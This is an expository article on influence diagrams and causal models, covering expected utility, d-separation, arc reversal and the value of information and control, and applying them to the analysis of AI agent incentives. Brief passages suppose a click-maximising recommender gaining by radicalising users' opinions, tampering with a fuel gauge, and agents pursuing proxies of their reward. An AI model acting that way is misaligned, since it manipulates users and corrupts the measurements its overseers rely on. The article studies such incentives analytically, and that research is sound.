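# Influence Diagrams and Structural Causal Models in the Analysis of Agent Incentives

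## Decisions, graphs and the question of incentives

An influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the uncertain facts, the choice, and whatever the chooser is trying to maximise, and its arrows show which of these affect which others. Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced influence diagrams in the late 1970s for decision analysis, which helps people and firms choose under uncertainty. More recently, researchers in AI safety have used a causal version to study the incentives of artificial agents, meaning which facts an agent would use if it had them and which parts of the world it has reason to change. An incentive in this sense follows from how the agent's score depends on its choices and on the rest of the world, and involves no claim about feelings or wishes.

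Most of the basic machinery fits inside a small problem about a party.

### Expected utility

A host must decide today whether to hold tomorrow's party outdoors or indoors. The probability of sun is 0.4. An outdoor party is worth 100 to the host in sun and 0 in rain, and an indoor party is worth 50 in either case. The expected utility of an option $d$ is the average of its values over the possible states of the weather $w$, each weighted by its probability:

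$$EU(d) = \sum_w P(w)\,u(d,w)$$

The expected utility is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 outdoors and 50 indoors, so the host should stay indoors. Going outdoors would be better if the probability of sun rose above one half.

The values here are utilities, which need not be sums of money, and the option with the highest average utility may not be the one with the highest average in dollars. A fuller version of the problem appears in a course sheet, *Decision Modeling and Analysis using DPL Software*, where a host named Kim can also use the porch. Kim's dollar values in sun and rain are 100 and 0 outdoors, 90 and 20 on the porch, and 40 and 50 indoors. With a 0.4 chance of sun, the porch has the highest average in dollars (48, against 46 indoors and 40 outdoors). But Kim is wary of risk, and her utility for $x$ dollars, $u(x) = \tfrac{4}{3}(1 - 2^{-x/50})$, flattens as $x$ grows. Indoors therefore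 has the highest average utility, about 0.63, compared with 0.57 for the porch and 0.40 for outdoors.

The usual justification for averaging utilities is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine (2026) restates for mathematicians in *Math for AI safety*. It concerns preferences among lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries, has no circular preferences, does not reverse its preferences abruptly when probabilities shift slightly, and keeps its preference between two lotteries when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Then there is a function $u$ such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected $u$. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, so the choice of scale does not affect which lottery the agent prefers. *Heckerthoughts* (2023), for example,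 uses a scale from 0 to 1 for a party problem with two options, with 0.7 for outdoors and 0.8 for indoors.

### The party as a diagram

The host's problem needs three nodes. Weather is a chance node, a variable that neither the agent nor its objective sets. Location is a decision node, a variable with no fixed mechanism, whose value the agent chooses. The third is a utility node, which decision analysts call a "value node". The agent maximises its expected value, or the expected sum if the diagram has several utility nodes. Arrows run from Weather and Location to the utility node. The absence of an arrow from Location to Weather represents the assumption that moving the party does not change the weather.

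Now suppose the host has a rain detector, which in Kim's course sheet gives the right reading 80% of the time, in both sun and rain. It enters the diagram as a second chance node, with an arrow from Weather to Detector and another from Detector to Location. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows only what the chooser will have observed before deciding. Here, that is the detector's reading. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter warns against taking such an arrow to show what the decision depends on, since everything in the diagram contributes to a good decision, including the probabilities and the payoffs.

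When the host can observe a detector reading before choosing, the host chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns a choice (or a probability for each choice) to every possible observation. With two readings and two locations, there are four deterministic policies. Always going outdoors is worth 40, and always staying indoors is worth 50. Going outdoors only when the detector indicates sun is worth 60. It is sunny and the detector indicates sun with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which contributes 32, and the detector indicates rain with probability 0.56, which contributes 28. Doing the opposite is worth 30. The optimal policy is therefore to follow the detector.

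### What the arrows mean for probabilities

Such a diagram is a directed acyclic graph, which means that its arrows have directions and that nobody can follow them back to where they started. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents, and the nodes reachable from it along the arrows are its descendants. If every node in the graph is a random variable, the probability of any complete assignment of values breaks up into one factor per node:

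$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $X_i$. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, illustrate this kind of graph with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, and the alarm affects whether the security company calls. If each of the four variables is a yes or a no, an arbitrary joint distribution takes 15 numbers to specify. The graph cuts this to eight: one for the burglar, one for the earthquake, four for the alarm (one per combination of its causes) and two for the call.

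An influence diagram differs in one respect. The modeller supplies a factor for every node except the decision, and the policy fills the gap. For the party with a detector, writing $w$ for the weather, $f$ for the reading, $l$ for the location and $\pi$ for the policy, the joint distribution is

$$P(w, f, l) = P(w)\,P(f \mid w)\,\pi(l \mid f)$$

and each policy yields its own distribution and its own expected utility. Current work still starts from these parts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) sets up its problem with chance, decision and utility variables, and with a joint distribution that the diagram and the policy together determine.

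Leaving an arrow out of a graph makes a stronger claim than including one, because an arrow permits a dependence without guaranteeing it. In an example from Shachter, two coin spins determine a prize, so both spins have arrows to Prize. If both coins are fair and the prize goes to a matching pair, an observer who sees one spin learns nothing about whether the prize is won, despite the arrow.

### d-separation

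Multiplying out these factors every time to find out which facts could be informative about which others would be tedious. d-separation is a test that needs only the graph. One traces the paths between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and then checks their direction at each node along the way. There are three patterns to learn, and Shachter's tutorial has an everyday example of each.

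In a chain, $A \to B \to C$, $A$ influences $C$ only through $B$. Suppose a stock's price yesterday affects its price today, which affects its price tomorrow, and yesterday's price has no direct effect on tomorrow's. Yesterday's price then helps to forecast tomorrow's, but adds nothing once today's price is known.

In a fork, $A \leftarrow B \to C$, $B$ is a common cause of $A$ and $C$. Many coins favour one side when spun on a table, so a run of heads is some evidence about the next spin. The spins share a cause, the bias of the coin, but do not affect each other. An observer who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the next spin from the earlier ones.

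In a collider, $A \to B \leftarrow C$, learning $B$ or any of its descendants creates a connection between $A$ and $C$, whereas learning the middle variable of a chain or a fork removes one. This is the structure people tend to get wrong. For example, a visitor to a friend's house starts to sneeze, which could be due to a cold or a cat allergy. The two conditions are unrelated before we learn of the sneezing, but once we know about it, ruling out the allergy makes the cold more likely.

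A set of known variables $Z$ blocks a path if the path contains either a chain or fork whose middle node is in $Z$, or a collider where neither the middle node nor any of its descendants is in $Z$. If $Z$ blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them.

Shachter's sneezing visitor also notices scratches on the furniture, which puts all three patterns on a single path: scratches ← cat → allergy → sneezing ← cold. Before the first sneeze, the collider at sneezing blocks the path, so scratched furniture is no evidence about colds. After the sneeze, the path is open, and the scratches make a cold less likely because they suggest a cat, and therefore an allergy that would explain the sneezing. If the friend then mentions owning a cat, the path closes again at the fork, because the scratches were relevant only as evidence of a cat.

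When $Z$ d-separates two variables, they are independent given $Z$ whatever probabilities the modeller assigns to the graph. When it does not, some choice of probabilities makes them dependent given $Z$, though other choices may leave them independent because effects cancel out, as in the coin contest. Incentive analysis also distinguishes between what a graph allows and what holds in a particular model. A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it.

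### From advice to prediction

Decision analysts drew influence diagrams for the person who had to make the decision. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, presented them as descriptions that computers could process and people in all walks of life could understand. Introducing the first journal publication of that paper, Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, recalled the common view that decision analysis is more about insight than about finding the option with the highest expected utility. He thought the diagrams' main strength was in communicating with people who are not experts. Shachter and Heckerman (2016), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, describe decision analysis as working out which interventions we want to make to improve our own prospects. The probabilities in such a diagram are the client's beliefs, and the utilities are the client's preferences.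 If the recommendation looks absurd, the client can object and the analyst will redraw the diagram.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use influence diagrams to predict what a machine learning system will do once training has fitted it to an objective, rather than to advise a decision maker. One of their examples is an algorithm that recommends posts to a user. The choice of posts is the decision node, the number of clicks is the utility node, and the user's opinions are a chance node between them, since posts can change opinions and opinions affect clicks. The designers want to know whether a system that maximises clicks could gain by making the user's opinions more extreme, which they would prefer it not to do.

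The change affects even how a choice is drawn. In Shachter's example of a medical screening test, the treatment that follows the test is a decision node if the patient is the one deciding. If the analyst is advising the clinic that offers the test, the treatment is someone else's choice, so it becomes a chance node, representing something uncertain to the clinic. An incentive analyst instead draws someone else's choice as the decision node, assuming that this other party is optimising. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2019 that this amounts to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, predicting a system by treating it as having goals and acting on them.

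A modeller can ask a client for probabilities, but for a system that does not exist yet, or a user population nobody has measured, the modeller often has only a rough idea of what affects what. Incentive analysis therefore relies on the graph's arrows and omits most of the numbers. In the party example, whether indoors is better than outdoors depends on the 0.4 probability, but the graph alone shows that the rain detector *could* matter to an optimal host and that a coin tossed in another city is irrelevant. Everitt and colleagues see this as a practical advantage, because a modeller who is unsure of the structure can repeat the analysis for several candidate graphs. They also concede that a purely graphical test can overestimate the incentives present.

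The results describe incentives but do not show how to build them into an agent. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a mechanism for building incentives into a running assistant, and distinguishes this from the earlier analysis, which takes a causal graph as given and derives from it what the agent has an incentive to do.

### What a prediction takes for granted

Three assumptions stand between such a graph and a forecast of behaviour.

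The diagram has to be right, because a single wrong independence assumption can be expensive, as Shachter shows with the history of contract bidding. The standard model, from 1956, implicitly assumed that a firm that knows its own bid would learn nothing more about the value of the contract from its competitors' bids. In fact the bids form a fork, with the value of the contract as their common cause, so winning an auction is evidence of having bid too much. Oil companies paid many extra millions of dollars for leases in the Gulf of Mexico before three analysts published the correction in 1971. An artificial agent adds a further difficulty, because its behaviour depends on what it believes as well as on what is true. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the destination. A diagram of the actual streets would not predict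 that. The modeller also cannot simply look up the agent's map, because an AI agent acquires its model of the world in training rather than from an engineer who writes it by hand.

The analysis also requires that an agent's way of choosing affect outcomes only through the decision itself. To compare policies at a decision node, the analyst swaps one for another and holds every other mechanism fixed. This is harmless in the party example, because the weather does not react to how the host makes decisions. It fails in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already guessed whether the agent will take one box or two and has filled the boxes accordingly. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) draws the agent's decision theory, its general way of choosing, as a possible cause of the prediction. The decision theory then affects the payoff without going through the act, and the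 paper's guarantee of optimality for one decision theory no longer applies. Everitt and colleagues listed a related limitation in 2019. Their diagrams let nothing flow backwards from a decision, which in effect limits them to agents that value an act only for what it causes.

Finally, the agent has to be optimal for the stated utility, which requires both competence and the right goal. Everitt and colleagues grant that perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defend it as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. That defence seems fair for claims about an agent's incentives, but weaker for predictions of what a particular system will do in the near term. The requirement about goals does not obviously get easier to meet as systems improve. Levine points out that an agent trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, especially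 when the conditions of use differ from those of training. A recommender trained on clicks might instead pursue something that merely correlated with clicks in the training data, in which case the modeller has put the wrong variable in the utility node.

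## Howard and Matheson's influence diagrams

Influence diagrams were in use for years before the paper that popularised them. Analysts at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) first drew them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and measure the value of the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected. Members of the team explained in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* that the region had too many possible scenarios for a conventional decision tree. They first saw the diagrams as a way to build smaller trees that needed fewer probabilities, then found that they also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to each other.

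SRI soon had a second reason to develop influence diagrams, because it was researching computer programs that would help people structure and solve decision problems. Miller (1974) reported on this research to the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in *Software Development for Decision Analysis*. A review of more than fifty SRI projects found that the hardest tasks for analysts were structuring a problem and evaluating a complex model. Miller had already written an internal memo called "Coalescence and Influence Diagrams", where coalescence means merging the parts of a tree that repeat one another. Miller, Howard, Matheson and two colleagues sent DARPA a fuller report in 1976. Howard and Matheson's paper circulated as a technical report from 1981 and appeared in a 1984 collection, but it remained hard to find. Horvitz arranged for the journal *Decision Analysis* to reprint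 it in 2005.

Commentators have disagreed about how much Howard and Matheson's paper mattered outside decision analysis. In *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, Judea Pearl argued that it had only a mild influence on research into automated reasoning. In his view, the original diagrams lacked a formal basis for tasks such as encoding independence and computing efficiently. Researchers turned instead to belief networks, which are graphs of chance nodes alone. In *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, Craig Boutilier thought the impact on AI had been substantial. Shachter, who developed much of the later theory, concedes that influence diagrams have not become as popular as belief networks.

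### The trouble with decision trees

A decision tree branches at every choice and every uncertain event, so each path from the root to a leaf is one complete scenario. In *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, Shenoy (2009) compares trees and diagrams on a small medical problem. A disease causes a pathological state, which causes a symptom. A physician sees whether the patient has the symptom and then decides whether to treat. The patient has the disease with probability 0.10. The pathological state occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 15% of those without it, and the symptom occurs in 70% of patients with the state and 20% of those without it. The physician's utilities are as follows.

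| | State and disease | State only | Disease only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The tree has four variables with two values each, so it has 16 paths. A tree with $n$ such variables has $2^n$ paths, which is more than a quadrillion when $n = 50$.

The tree is also awkward to fill in. Its branches follow the order in which facts become known, so it starts with the symptom and requires the probability of the disease given the symptom and the state. But it is usually easier to estimate how often a disease produces a symptom than how often a symptom indicates a disease, so the analyst has to convert all the probabilities before drawing the tree.

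Independence is also hard to see in a tree. In this problem the symptom depends on the disease only through the pathological state, so a physician who knew the state would learn nothing more about the disease from the symptom. The tree shows this only by repeating the same probability of disease, 0.3721, on four branches. An analyst who notices the repetition can merge the matching subtrees, but only if the tree puts the disease after the state. Miller's report mentions an extreme case, the Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Such a process is fairly easy to analyse, but its tree is infinitely large unless matching subtrees are merged.

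### What each arrow commits the modeller to

The influence diagram for the medical problem has five nodes and six arrows. Three arrows form a chain from Disease to State to Symptom to the treatment decision. The other three run to the utility node from Disease, State and the decision. The modeller supplies five probabilities and the eight utilities in the table, all in the form the problem states them.

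The meaning of an arrow depends on the kind of node it enters. Detwarasiti and Shachter (2005), in *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, call an arrow into a chance node conditional, because the modeller gives that node's probabilities separately for each combination of its parents' values. An arrow into a utility node is functional, because the utility is a function of the nodes that point to it. Only information links, the arrows into decision nodes, show what the chooser knows. For example, disease lies upstream of the treatment decision, but the physician does not observe it. An influence diagram represents probability and observation separately, whereas a decision tree has to use one ordering for both.

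Missing arrows express most of the strong assumptions in an influence diagram, as they do in a graph without decisions. Here the modeller has omitted the arrows from Disease to Symptom and from Symptom to the utility node. The second omission means that the symptom does not matter in itself once the disease, state and treatment are fixed. Adding an unnecessary arrow into either node would be a much less serious mistake than omitting a necessary one. With an arrow from Disease to Symptom, the modeller would need four symptom probabilities instead of two, but could still enter equal numbers wherever the disease makes no difference. So a modeller who is unsure about a conditional or functional arrow should usually draw it.

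That advice does not apply to information links. Such a link means that the observation will be available to the chooser, who may or may not use it. If the modeller adds a link from Disease to the treatment decision as a precaution, the solution will be a policy that no physician could follow, because it requires knowing the disease.

### Remembering earlier decisions

Influence diagrams with several decisions usually also assume *no-forgetting*, which means that the decisions have a fixed order and each has information links from all earlier decisions and from everything observed before them. In Shachter's example, a patient may have herpes encephalitis, a brain infection that is likely to be fatal without treatment. The patient first decides whether to have a biopsy and then whether to take a drug, and both can have serious side effects. When deciding about the drug, the patient remembers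 whether there was a biopsy and what it showed. Analysts often leave these information links out of the diagram because readers can infer them.

Perfect recall is a natural assumption for one person with a good memory, but it is often false for an organisation. Detwarasiti and Shachter describe a shipyard with two sales managers, each of whom negotiates a price for a ship without knowing what the other has been offered. They treat the firm as a single decision maker with imperfect recall. Howard and Matheson's original diagrams could represent such a case, but their solution method assumed perfect recall. Without it, the usual procedure of solving the last decision first and working backwards can fail, because each manager's best policy depends on the other's. Detwarasiti and Shachter instead look for stable policies, a concept that combines optimality with equilibrium from game theory.

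Sometimes an agent does not need a perfect memory. In a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice, the agent picks an action at each stage, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The no-forgetting assumption gives the agent access to the whole history, but the current state already contains everything from that history that is relevant to the next choice.

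### Solving a diagram one node at a time

At first the diagrams were only a way to represent a problem. Scott Olmsted showed in a 1983 Stanford dissertation how to solve them without building a tree, and Shachter put the method on a firm mathematical footing in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986). The algorithm removes nodes until only a utility node is left, which then holds the best attainable expected utility. It uses these operations:

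- If a decision node or an unobserved chance node has no children, delete it, because it cannot affect the utility.
- If a chance node's only child is the utility node, average the utility over the chance node's values and delete it. Its parents become parents of the utility node.
- If a decision node's only child is the utility node, and the chooser observes all the utility node's other parents, pick the best choice for each observation. Record these choices as the optimal policy and delete the decision node.
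- If a chance node that has to go still points to other chance nodes, reverse those arrows first.

If there are several utility nodes, the algorithm also adds them together, preferably as late as possible so that each calculation stays small.

*Arc reversal* is an application of Bayes' theorem. Take an arrow from $A$ to $B$, and let $c$ stand for the values of all the other parents of either node. The new probabilities are

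$$P(b \mid c) = \sum_a P(a \mid c)\,P(b \mid a, c), \qquad P(a \mid b, c) = \frac{P(a \mid c)\,P(b \mid a, c)}{P(b \mid c)}$$

The arrow now runs from $B$ to $A$, and each node has inherited the other's parents. The joint distribution is unchanged. Reversal is impossible if a second directed path leads from $A$ to $B$, because the new arrow would close a cycle.

In the medical problem, the treatment decision cannot be removed first, because the utility depends on the disease and the state, which the physician does not observe. Shenoy starts by removing Disease, which requires reversing its arrow to State. The probability of the state is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.215. The probability of the disease is 0.08 / 0.215 = 0.3721 given the state, and 0.02 / 0.785 = 0.0255 given that the state is absent.

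Disease now points only to the utility node, so we can remove it by averaging over its values. Treating a patient who has the state has an expected utility of 0.3721 × 10 + 0.6279 × 6 = 7.488. The same calculation gives 4.102 for treating a patient without the state, 1.256 for not treating a patient with the state, and 9.771 for not treating a patient without it.

State is the next to go, after a reversal of its arrow to Symptom. The probability of the symptom is 0.215 × 0.70 + 0.785 × 0.20 = 0.3075, and the probability of the state is 0.4894 given the symptom and 0.0931 without it. Averaging over the state leaves a utility that depends only on the symptom and the treatment:

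| | Symptom | No symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 5.759 | 4.417 |
| Do not treat | 5.603 | 8.978 |

The physician observes the symptom, so the decision node can now be removed. The best policy is to treat only patients who have the symptom, for whom treatment is narrowly better than no treatment. The expected utility of this policy, averaged over the symptom, is 0.3075 × 5.759 + 0.6925 × 8.978 = 7.988.

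Shenoy counts 49 arithmetic operations for this method and 59 for the tree, even with the tree's repeated parts merged. The method needs fewer because it works on one node and its neighbours at a time instead of on the full joint distribution. The saving is small here, but the same local calculation makes some large problems solvable. The order in which nodes are removed affects the amount of calculation but not the answer. If we had removed State first, reversing its arrow to Symptom would have added an arrow from Disease to Symptom. Disease and Symptom would still be independent given State, but the graph would no longer show it.

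Shenoy also finds that arc reversal performs divisions that later multiplications cancel, and that the diagrams are a poor fit for very asymmetric problems, where the available choices and relevant uncertainties depend heavily on what has happened so far. A tree handles these problems easily because each branch can have its own choices and uncertainties.

An analyst who prefers a tree can get one from the diagram by the same reversals. The analyst must reverse any arrow from a variable that the chooser has not observed at some decision to one observed before that decision, such as the arrow from State to Symptom. Shachter reports that at least one such arrow is always reversible, so the analyst can keep reversing until none remain. Reversing the arrow from Disease to State and then the one from State to Symptom, without deleting anything, produces the chain Symptom → State → Disease. The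 tree then starts with the symptom, branches on the treatment, and ends with the state and the disease.

### Arrows that are not causes

In Howard and Matheson's diagrams, an arrow between chance nodes means that knowing about one event is relevant to another, which can be true even when neither event affects the other. Howard later preferred the word "relevance" to "influence" for this reason, according to the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*. The last chain represents the probabilities correctly, even though relieving a symptom does not cure the disease behind it.

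Shachter illustrates the difference with a vehicle that needs a full fuel tank to complete its mission and has a gauge that shows whether the tank is full. One graph has arrows from Tank to Gauge and from Tank to Mission. Another has the chain Gauge → Tank → Mission. Both imply that the gauge and the mission are independent given the tank, and any probabilities that fit one graph fit the other.

Suppose that the tank is full half the time and the gauge is right 90% of the time. A driver who sees the gauge at full should be 90% confident that the tank is full, whichever graph we use. If the driver can instead set the gauge by hand, we turn Gauge into a decision node and cut any arrows that enter it. In the first graph, forcing the needle to full leaves the probability of a full tank at one half. In the second, the arrow from Gauge to Tank remains, so the same action appears to raise that probability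 to 90% and improve the mission's prospects. Only the first graph is what Shachter calls a causal network, one that remains valid when a chance node becomes a decision.

An ordinary influence diagram needs causal meaning only for the effects of its decisions, since deliberating would be pointless if the decision maker did not expect a choice to affect its descendants. Elsewhere in the diagram, the right probabilities are enough to advise a client on the decisions it contains, which is why Shachter's algorithm can reverse arrows freely. But the original diagram does not include the action of tampering with the gauge. Records of the tank and the gauge in normal use cannot show whether an agent would gain by tampering, because they fit both graphs equally well.

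## The value of knowing a variable and of controlling it

The *value of information* is the gain in best attainable expected utility from observing a variable before deciding. The *value of control* is the gain from choosing how the variable depends on its causes, which can be as simple as fixing its value. Decision analysts calculate each by solving one diagram with the change and one without it, then subtracting the expected utilities.

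Ronald Howard introduced the value of information in 1966, using the example of a company bidding for a contract. The company does not know what the work will cost or how low its rivals will bid. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal the lowest rival bid. The company would then bid just under that figure if doing so would cover the expected cost of the work, and otherwise let the contract go. The most it should pay the clairvoyant is the resulting rise in its expected profit. Everitt and colleagues trace the value of control to work by Shachter in 1986 and by James Matheson in 1990. For the value of control, the imaginary helper is a wizard, who can change a variable as well as foresee it.

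### The party with a clairvoyant and a wizard

Without help, the party host stays indoors and gets 50. To price a clairvoyant who knows tomorrow's weather, we add an information link from Weather to Location. The host will go outdoors if the clairvoyant foresees sun, which has a probability of 0.4, and stay indoors otherwise. This policy is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70, so the clairvoyant's answer is worth 20. In general, the value of observing $X$ before a single decision that does not affect it is

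$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_d EU(d \mid x) \;-\; \max_d EU(d)$$

We find the value of controlling the weather by turning Weather into a decision node. The host chooses sun, holds the party outdoors and gets 100, so control is worth 50.

These differences are in units of utility. They are also fair prices in dollars if the host's utility is the dollar value of the party. If the host is wary of risk, paying a fee may change how much the remaining risk bothers them, which can complicate the calculation of a fair price. Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012) note that exact formulas exist for linear and exponential utility functions. With either function, a fee lowers the value of every option by the same amount, so it never alters the choice.

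Kim, the host who can also use the porch, has an exponential utility function. Without a clairvoyant, her best plan is as good to her as getting $46 for sure. With one, it is as good as getting $66 for sure, so she should pay up to about $20 for the clairvoyant's help. A host with the same three options who cared only about the average payoff would pay up to $22.

### A detector that is sometimes wrong

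Real sources of information are usually imperfect, like the rain detector that is right 80% of the time. The modeller knows how likely each reading is in each kind of weather, but the host needs the probability of sun given the reading. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other:

$$P(\text{sun} \mid \text{reads sun}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.32}{0.44} \approx 0.73$$

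The same calculation gives 0.08 / 0.56 ≈ 0.14 for the probability of sun when the detector indicates rain. An outdoor party is therefore worth about 73 when the detector indicates sun and 14 when it indicates rain, compared with 50 indoors, so the host does best to follow the detector. That policy is worth 60, 10 more than staying indoors regardless, so the detector is worth 10, half as much as the clairvoyant.

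A host who already has the detector should pay the clairvoyant only 10, because the expected utility rises from 60 to 70 instead of from 50 to 70. A host who has already heard from the clairvoyant should pay nothing for the detector. The value of observing a variable therefore depends on what else the agent observes. It also depends on when the agent observes the variable. *The Value of Information and Control*, a textbook chapter section, illustrates the effect of timing with an agent that receives a report of a possible fire, decides whether to check for smoke, and then decides whether to call for help. Knowing whether someone has tampered with the alarm is worth 1.3 if the agent learns it just before deciding whether to call, and 1.7 if the agent learns it before deciding whether to check.

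An imperfect source can also be worth much less than its accuracy suggests. If the detector is right with probability $q$ in both sun and rain, following it is worth $20 + 50q$, which exceeds 50 only when $q$ is above 0.6. A detector that is right 60% of the time is informative about the weather, but it is worth nothing to this host, because even a reading of sun raises the chance of sun to only one half.

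Imperfect control can also have no value. A wizard who could raise the chance of sun from 0.4 to 0.5 would be worth nothing, because the host would still do no better than 50. A wizard who could raise it to 0.75 would be worth 25. In *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, Matheson and Matheson (2005) treat both observation and control as interventions that modify the original problem, and propose a measure that rates the quality of each intervention from 0 to 1. One purpose of this measure is to prevent bad advice when a perfect intervention would be very valuable but a slightly imperfect one would not.

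### Why free information cannot hurt

The detector turned out to be worth zero or more at every level of accuracy, and this holds for any free observation by a single decision maker. The host can always ignore the reading and do what would have been best without it. In symbols,

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_d EU(d \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_d \sum_x P(x)\,EU(d \mid x)$$

On the left, the host picks the best option separately for each observation, while on the right the host must use one option for all of them. The two sides are equal when some option is best whatever the host observes, so information has value only if it could change the decision.

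The argument assumes that nothing else changes when the host gets the information, which may be false if other people can react. Buyers may pay an average price for a used car when they believe that the seller knows no more about it than they do. If they learn that the seller has inspected it, they may suspect that it is for sale because the inspection went badly, and offer less. The seller might therefore have got a better price without inspecting the car.

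O'Reilly's *How Much Is It Worth to Know?*, a chapter for managers, states that neither information nor control has value unless the decision maker is willing to change the decision. This is true of information, but control can have value even when the decision stays the same. If the chance of sun were 0.6, the host would already choose to be outdoors, for an expected utility of 60. A wizard who guaranteed sun would raise that to 100 without any change of location.

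### Facts that depend on the choice

Suppose the host wants to know whether the guests will get wet before choosing a location. This depends on the location as well as the weather, so the diagram has an arrow from Location to a chance node for wet guests. Adding an information link from that node back to Location would create a cycle, so there would be no valid second diagram to use in the subtraction.

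McNamee and Celona (2008), in *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, use the example of a firm considering strict cost controls to explain the problem with learning a variable before making a decision that affects it. If the firm could learn its future costs before choosing, news of low costs would suggest that it was about to adopt the controls that caused them. The calculation also fails, because reversing the arrow from the decision to the costs by Bayes' theorem requires a probability for each choice, and a decision node has none until someone specifies a policy.

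Analysts get around this by asking the clairvoyant a different question, such as whether the guests *would* get wet if the party were outdoors. The answer depends on the weather but not on where the host holds the party, so it can go into the diagram as a chance node with an information link to Location. Howard described this method in 1990. It represents each outcome that a decision affects using the decision itself and an uncertain rule for how the outcome responds to it. A diagram is in *canonical form* when every such outcome is represented this way.

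Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, apply the method to a person deciding whether to quit smoking. It makes no sense to assign a value to knowing in advance whether this person will get lung cancer, since the decision affects that. But one can assign a value to knowing how cancer would depend on smoking. The person might get cancer only if they smoke, whether or not they smoke, or in neither case. A fourth possibility, cancer only if they don't smoke, is unlikely. Nobody can observe this dependence directly, but a test of how susceptible the person's lung tissue is to tobacco smoke could provide evidence about it. The value of knowing the dependence perfectly is an upper limit on the value of the test.

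### Setting a reading or improving it

Controlling the weather is straightforward because nothing in the party diagram causes it. The detector's reading depends on the weather, so a wizard could set the reading or choose how it responds to the weather. The following table shows the best the host can do under several such choices, assuming the host knows which one the wizard made.

| How the detector responds | Best attainable expected utility |
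|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, as before | 60 |
| Always indicates sun | 50 |
| Always indicates rain | 50 |
| Always right | 70 |
| Always wrong | 70 |

Fixing the reading at sun lowers the expected utility from 60 to 50. The host would most like to see a reading of sun, but only because it is evidence of good weather, and a fixed reading gives no information about the weather. Making the detector perfectly accurate raises the expected utility from 60 to 70, as hiring the clairvoyant would. A detector that is always wrong does equally well, since the host can do the opposite of what it suggests. The value of controlling the detector is therefore 10, which the wizard provides by making the reading more informative about the weather.

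Shachter and Heckerman make the same distinction for a firm that must decide how much stock to hold before it knows the demand. Setting the sales forecast to "highest demand" does not raise profits, so they put the value of that intervention at zero. Improving the forecast does have value, and if the forecast has as many possible values as demand does, the best possible forecast is worth as much as knowing demand in advance. They call the gain from fixing a variable at its best value the "value of do", and reserve "value of control" for the gain from choosing the variable's best response to its causes.

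The fire alarm problem in *The Value of Information and Control* shows that the value of controlling a variable can depend heavily on what the agent knows. The original problem has an expected utility of −22.6. If the agent has to decide whether there will be smoke without knowing whether there is a fire, this falls to −23.2, because smoke no longer indicates fire. If the agent observes whether there is a fire before controlling the smoke, and still knows this when deciding whether to call, the expected utility rises to −2.0, with nearly all of the gain coming from the observation.

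A wizard's intervention must also affect the rest of the world only through the variable the client asked about. Matheson and Matheson call such an intervention pure. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate the danger of an impure one with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. A more ordinary example is a software upgrade that fixes the known bugs but introduces new ones. Replacing the chance node Bugs Fixed with a decision node would overstate the upgrade's value because it would leave out the new bugs.

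### Budgets for data and new options

Analysts use the clairvoyant and the wizard to set limits on spending. In McNamee and Celona's main teaching example, an instrument maker called Positronics is bidding for a job against a rival called Anode. The job could cost Positronics $200,000, $400,000 or $600,000, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Anode could bid $400,000, $600,000 or $800,000, with probabilities 0.35, 0.5 and 0.15. Positronics is considering bids of $300,000, $500,000 and $700,000. The best bid is $500,000, which wins with probability 0.65 and has an expected profit of $65,000.

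Knowing Anode's bid would change this plan only if Anode were going to bid $800,000. Positronics would then raise its own bid to $700,000 and gain another $200,000. The probability that Anode bids $800,000 is 0.15, so knowing its bid is worth $30,000. Knowing its own costs would be worth $20,000 to Positronics. Knowing both would be worth $51,300, slightly more than the sum, so an analyst cannot value several facts separately and add the results.

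Positronics had no ethical way to find out Anode's bid, but it could learn about its own costs by building a prototype. Its president at first approved one on the condition that it cost well under $20,000, the value of perfect information. The production engineer then estimated how reliably an expensive prototype would indicate an expensive job. Given these estimates, the prototype was worth only $8,000. McNamee and Celona remark that companies often spend more on gathering information than the information is worth.

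Perfect control of costs would guarantee the lowest cost and raise the expected profit to $195,000. Such control is therefore worth $130,000, more than six times as much as knowing the costs, and no programme of extraordinary cost controls could be worth more. To value an actual programme, the analyst estimates the probabilities of high and low costs under it and solves the problem again.

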